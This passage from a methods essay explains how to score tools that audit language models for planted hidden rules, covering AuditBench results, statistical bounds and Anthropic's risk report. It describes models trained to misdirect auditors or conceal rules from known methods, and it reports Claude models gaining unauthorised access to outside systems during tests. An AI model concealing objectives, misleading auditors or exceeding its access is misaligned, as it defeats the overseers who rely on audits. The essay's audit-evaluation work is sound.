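Every method also needs a baseline investigator with the same answers and no tool, and another that knows what kind of rule to look for. The team should repeat the comparison with different numbers of answers, perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000, and let investigators choose some of the applications. To test lie detectors, auditors should also use a base model that reasons in writing, so that the red team can check whether it knows its own rule. They should include control questions, like those Cooney and colleagues used, about things the model has no reason to lie about. For example, they could ask whether age affects the model's decisions when it doesn't. A detector that reacts to both kinds of question may be responding to the subject rather than the lie.

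## Reporting the scores

The loan testbed would produce results for 144 models with planted rules and 36 clean decoys. A single success rate per method would be of little use to scientists or auditors. Weber and colleagues advise people who run benchmarks to define the benchmark's purpose at the start and summarise the results in terms of that purpose. The team has two purposes, so it needs two report forms, even when both describe the same method.

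### A form for knowledge extraction

Suppose the team tests a new white-box method on the 36 unhidden models and the 18 unhidden decoys. With invented results, the report could look like this:

| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| Models the score is meant for | Loan models that nobody trained to hide anything |
| Mean recovery over rules and recipes | 75% (27 of 36) |
| Recovery by recipe | Conversations 11 of 12, DPO 9 of 12, altered original data 7 of 12 |
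| Share of reported rules that are false | 25% (9 of 36 reports) |
| Gain over a black-box baseline | 19 percentage points |
| 95% interval for the gain | 0 to 39 points |

The first line names the models included in the average, so a biologist who works with protein networks can see that the score doesn't cover networks like theirs.

The team chose to give every rule and recipe equal weight in the mean recovery. A scientist who thinks that altering the original data is closest to ordinary learning could give that recipe half the weight, and the mean would fall to 71%. Readers can reweight the mean only if the team publishes the rate for each recipe. The mean should also include models for which the method returned nothing. Weber and colleagues note that methods sometimes fail to produce a result, for instance because they run too long, and that people who run benchmarks should be open about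 how they handle these cases. The method returned nothing for three models, and the team counts them as misses.

The method reported 36 rules. Of these, 27 were right, six were wrong descriptions of models that had a planted rule, and three came from decoys. A quarter of the reports were therefore false, but that share depends on the fraction of models that contain a rule, which was two thirds in this test. The method gave a false report on one model in six, whether or not the model had a rule. If a scientist applied it to 100 networks and only ten contained a rule, it would produce about 7.5 true reports and 16.7 false ones, so 69% of the reports would be false. The team should publish separate counts for planted models and decoys so that readers can redo this calculation. Some methods let users set a target, such as 5% false finds, and Weber and colleagues recommend checking whether a method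 meets its target.

The baseline investigator, which has no access to the models' internals, recovered 20 of the 36 rules, seven fewer than the new method. This comparison is fair only if the team took similar care over both. Weber and colleagues warn against tuning a new method extensively while running its competitors on default settings. Readers should also know whether the method's developers ran the test. A weak baseline can make almost any tool look useful, as the vote among random trees in Pando showed.

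The interval is wide because there are only 12 rules. Three models that share a rule aren't three independent tests, since a rule that is easy to guess is easy to guess in all of them. The team should therefore calculate the gain for each rule and use

mean gain ± t × s/√R,

where R is the number of rules, s is the standard deviation of the gain across rules, and t is about 2.2 for 12 rules. Suppose that, out of three models per rule, the method recovered two more than the baseline on two rules, one more on four rules, the same number on five, and one fewer on the last. The mean gain is then 19.4 points and s is 30 points, so the interval runs from 0.4 to 38.5 points. The method probably helps, but it might add almost nothing. With 48 rules and the same spread, the interval would be less than half as wide.

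### A form for audits

For auditing, the team tests the same method at all four concealment levels, and on the 18 decoys that had concealment training:

| Line | Result |
|---|---|
| No hiding | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Refusal to confess | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Active misdirection | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Method-aware concealment | 6 of 36 (17%) |
| Lowest group | Method-aware models made with altered original data: 1 of 12 (8%, interval 0.2% to 38%) |
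| False alarms on clean decoys | 2 of 18 (11%, interval 1% to 35%) |
| What the adversary knew | The full written procedure and the results of its own trials |
| What the adversary could do | Retrain the weights, with 100 trials per model, as long as the rule still held in 95% of test cases |
| What the investigator could do | Spend eight hours on each model and report one rule |
| Combined average | None |

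The form lists the levels separately because an auditor may have reason to expect one more than another. The lowest-scoring group shows where the method is weakest, but the group is small, and the lowest of a dozen scores is low partly by chance. The team should therefore retest the method on new models of that type before relying on the 8%.

Few testbeds have enough decoys to estimate a method's false-alarm rate precisely. With 18, this team can't tell a method that flags one clean model in a hundred from one that flags a third of them. Estimating a false-alarm rate of about 10% to within five points would take roughly 140 decoys. Decoys are the easiest part of the testbed to expand because they need no planted rule and no check that the rule survived.

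A success rate of 17% would be respectable against a red team that could rewrite the weights and rehearse the audit 100 times, but very poor against one that could only add a sentence to the prompt. The score also depends on the investigator's limits. If the investigator could report ten rules per model instead of one, the success rates would rise, and the false alarms might too.

The combined average would be 55% (79 of 144). If the team had run out of money before building the method-aware models, the average would have been 68%. The method would have looked better only because the test was easier, so the form omits the average.

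### What AuditBench's average conceals

The best tool in AuditBench, batches of text completions, succeeded in 58.0% of audits. AuditBench has four groups of 14 models, and Sheshadri and colleagues audited every model equally often, so this is a plain average of four group rates. They report rates of 86.6% and 82.6% for the two groups that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. The other two groups, which learned from example conversations, must therefore average

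(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4%.

The lower of those two rates can't be above 31.4%. The paper shows both rates only in charts, but its text is consistent with this calculation. It describes the tool's gains on models trained on conversations as modest, and says they largely disappear after the stronger training against confession.

The 58% therefore depends on the decision to use documents for half of the models. If three quarters of the models had learned from documents, the tool would have scored about 71% with the same group rates. With one quarter, it would have scored about 45%.

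Averages can also hide differences between behaviours. An investigator that could read summaries of automated test conversations did slightly worse overall than one that could only chat. But in 41 of 64 audits it found the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, compared with 17 for chat alone. It found the concern about animal welfare less often, in 37 audits compared with 60. An auditor who worries mainly about models that agree too readily would therefore do better with the summaries, despite their lower average.

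User sampling in batches is another example. One model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The investigator found this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits in one group and 14 of 16 in another when it sampled users in batches, but rarely when it used chat alone. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue it needed. Two tools with similar averages may reveal different behaviours, so auditors need the results for each behaviour to choose tools that complement each other.

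It also matters whether a rate counts audits or models. If chat succeeds in 35.5% of audits, it might solve 35.5% of the models every time and the rest never, in which case repeating the audits would solve no more models. Or it might solve every model 35.5% of the time, in which case 16 audits of each model would solve practically all of them at least once. The results for individual behaviours show that the actual pattern is between these two. A report should therefore state how many models the method never solved across repeated audits.

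The report should also say which models were used to develop the tools, because this affects who can expect the same results. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, covering six behaviours, and all 12 came from the groups with the weaker training against confession. Weber and colleagues advise against developing and evaluating a method on the same data, because the results tend to be too optimistic. This overlap might explain part of the gap between the easier and harder groups, and separate scores for the eight behaviours not used in development would help to show how much.

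The investigator was a small model that wrote 25,000 tokens before it had to guess. In two thirds of the audits that offered ordinary text completion, it never used the tool. The score for that set-up, which was about the same as for chat alone, therefore mostly reflects this investigator's behaviour.

### How much a perfect score would prove

Suppose a future tool identified the planted behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the miss rate is m and the test includes n independent models, the chance of no misses is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

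m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 56, the bound is 5.2%. But AuditBench has only 14 behaviours, each planted in four models. If a tool that finds a behaviour in one model always finds it in the other three, the four models count as one test, so n = 14 and the bound is 19.3%.

The right number probably lies between these. Statisticians adjust for this kind of overlap with

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

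where k is the number of models per behaviour and ρ is the correlation between their results. With k = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the 56 models are worth about 22 independent ones, and the bound is 12.5%. Repeated audits of the same model add much less than they seem to. Someone who treated all 896 audits with one tool as independent would calculate a bound of 0.3%, which is far too confident.

Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 independent models with no misses. Nobody has built a testbed with 299 different hidden behaviours, so a score alone isn't yet enough evidence that a method misses fewer than 1% of hidden objectives.

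All these bounds would apply to a new behaviour planted in the same way, but not to a model whose makers studied the tool and looked for a way to hide the behaviour from it.

### What a clean audit is worth

Once auditors have a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, they can work out how much a clean result should reassure them. Let π be the chance that a model has a hidden objective before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the chance is

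π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

For illustration, take π = 5% and f = 10%. Of 1,000 such models, 50 have a hidden objective and 950 don't. The audit clears 855 of the 950 and falsely accuses the other 95. The rest depends on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Hidden objectives missed | All clean results | Risk after a clean result | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
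| 90% | 5 | 860 | 0.6% | 32% |
| 58% | 21 | 876 | 2.4% | 23% |
| 22% | 39 | 894 | 4.4% | 10% |

With a detection rate of 90%, a clean audit cuts the risk from 5% to 0.6%. With a rate of 22%, it leaves the risk at 4.4%, so the developer has learned very little. The 22% figure is about what AuditBench's investigator averaged across tools in the hardest group. It is only a rough estimate of the detection rate, because AuditBench measured how often the investigator named the right behaviour, and an investigator could raise an alarm while naming the wrong one. If the detection rate were equal to the false-alarm rate, a clean result would leave the risk at 5%.

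Suppose a developer weighs the harm from both kinds of error and decides to release a model only if the risk is below 1%. The audit with 90% detection would be enough, but the one with 22% wouldn't. In a borderline case, the decision can depend on how the developer counts the test models. If all 56 models in AuditBench count as independent, a perfect score puts the upper bound on the miss rate at 5.2%, and a clean audit would leave a risk of up to 0.3%. If only the 14 behaviours count as independent, the risk could be up to 1.1%, which is too high.

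Repeating a weak audit may not make up for its weakness. If ten audits with 22% detection were independent and all came back clean, the risk would fall to 1.2%. But if a model defeats the tool in the same way each time, the repeats add no information, and the risk stays at 4.4%.

A reader's estimate of the risk before an audit matters as much as the audit itself. Someone who starts out thinking there is an even chance of a hidden objective will still put the risk at 10% after a clean audit with 90% detection. The people who run a testbed can't settle disagreements about the starting estimate, so they should publish the detection and false-alarm rates and let readers supply their own.

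### What current audit evidence supports

Developers already use audits in arguments about whether their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. It supports this with experience of earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, details of how the company trained these models, and an alignment assessment of them. The first three help set the starting figure in the calculation above, and the assessment corresponds to the audit.

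Anthropic describes the misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind of evidence alone, and as "very unlikely" based on all four together. Combining them is reasonable as long as they can't all be wrong for the same reason. But if earlier models seem safe because earlier audits found nothing, a blind spot shared by all the audits would weaken two of the four kinds of evidence at once. Anthropic lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, that they may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that some misalignment may appear only in situations that are hard to find. Any of these could lower the true detection rate without changing the score on a testbed.

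In October 2026, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, reviewed this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

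This review supports a claim about harm much more than a claim about detection. If a model can't do much damage, a developer can tolerate an audit that misses a lot. But that reassurance weakens as models become more capable, even if the quality of the audits stays the same. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". A reader who remembers only the second half of that heading might wrongly conclude that METR vouched for the audits.

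Jurkovic and colleagues also call their review relatively lightweight and say they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. An audit report should include such details, since a review of a developer's argument is much weaker evidence than an independent test of its models.

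Anthropic's search for security incidents shows that a clean result can depend on which transcripts people search. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed while gathering material for METR in August, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

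Finding four known incidents again checks the search against a known answer, as planted rules do, but the sample is small. If the four were independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 53%. They all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are closer to one case than four, and with one case the bound rises to 95%. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the wider search. The search may well miss far fewer incidents than these bounds allow. To find out, the company could hide a few hundred varied, staged incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

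Outsiders find this kind of evidence hard to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies do publish results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. A developer that reports an audit should therefore state whether it trained the model on similar tests. It should also state how many earlier versions failed, since repeated retraining can select for problems that the audit misses.

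Anthropic's interpretability researchers make modest claims about their own tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team had moved away from trying to understand models completely, which had proved difficult, and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on them, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

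One reason for the change is that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A white-box tool that adds nothing to reading a model's words today might add a great deal when the next model writes down less of its thinking. A team that reports a gain over a black-box baseline should therefore name the model on which it measured the gain.

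The team also uses interpretability to investigate why a model misbehaved after someone has noticed the misbehaviour. This is a different task from finding a hidden objective that nobody suspects. A good record in such investigations would be a reason to trust a tool's explanations of known incidents, but it wouldn't provide a detection rate for the audit form.

### Scores used for the wrong purpose

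A developer might argue that a clean result from a tool with a 58% success rate cuts the risk by about half, from 5% to 2.4%. But if the model under audit is like those in AuditBench's hardest group, the detection rate is at most 31.4%, and the risk after a clean result is at least 3.9%. If the model can adapt to the tool, the audit may not reduce the risk at all.

When nobody knows which group a model resembles, the average score is the best available guess if the four groups are equally likely. But their equal sizes come from the design of the testbed, and nobody knows how often real hidden objectives resemble each group. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of model for this reason. A developer who wants to use an average should state how likely each group is and why, though even a well-chosen average is the wrong standard for a model that may be scheming.

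The opposite mistake is to conclude from a low score on hidden rules that scientists shouldn't use a method either. For the invented method that recovered 75% of unhidden rules and 17% of method-aware ones, a critic might cite the 17% as proof that it doesn't really read the model. Failure under concealment can reveal that a method relied on a superficial cue, such as the model's own description of its reasons. If the models that scientists study lack that cue, the method will fail on them too. But the red team may have removed something that ordinary training reliably leaves in place, so its success doesn't settle whether the method would fail on those models. Scientists can find out by testing the method on unhidden models without the cue.

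A scientist rarely needs a complete account of a model's mechanisms to learn science from it. The researchers who extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, for example, explained only a small part of what the network had learned. Anthropic's team changed its priorities after finding a complete account hard to reach, and someone could mistake that change for evidence against learning science from models.

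For a scientist whose source may be withholding what it knows, the low scores on the audit form (72% for models that refuse to confess and 56% for models that misdirect) are better guides than the 75% on the extraction form.
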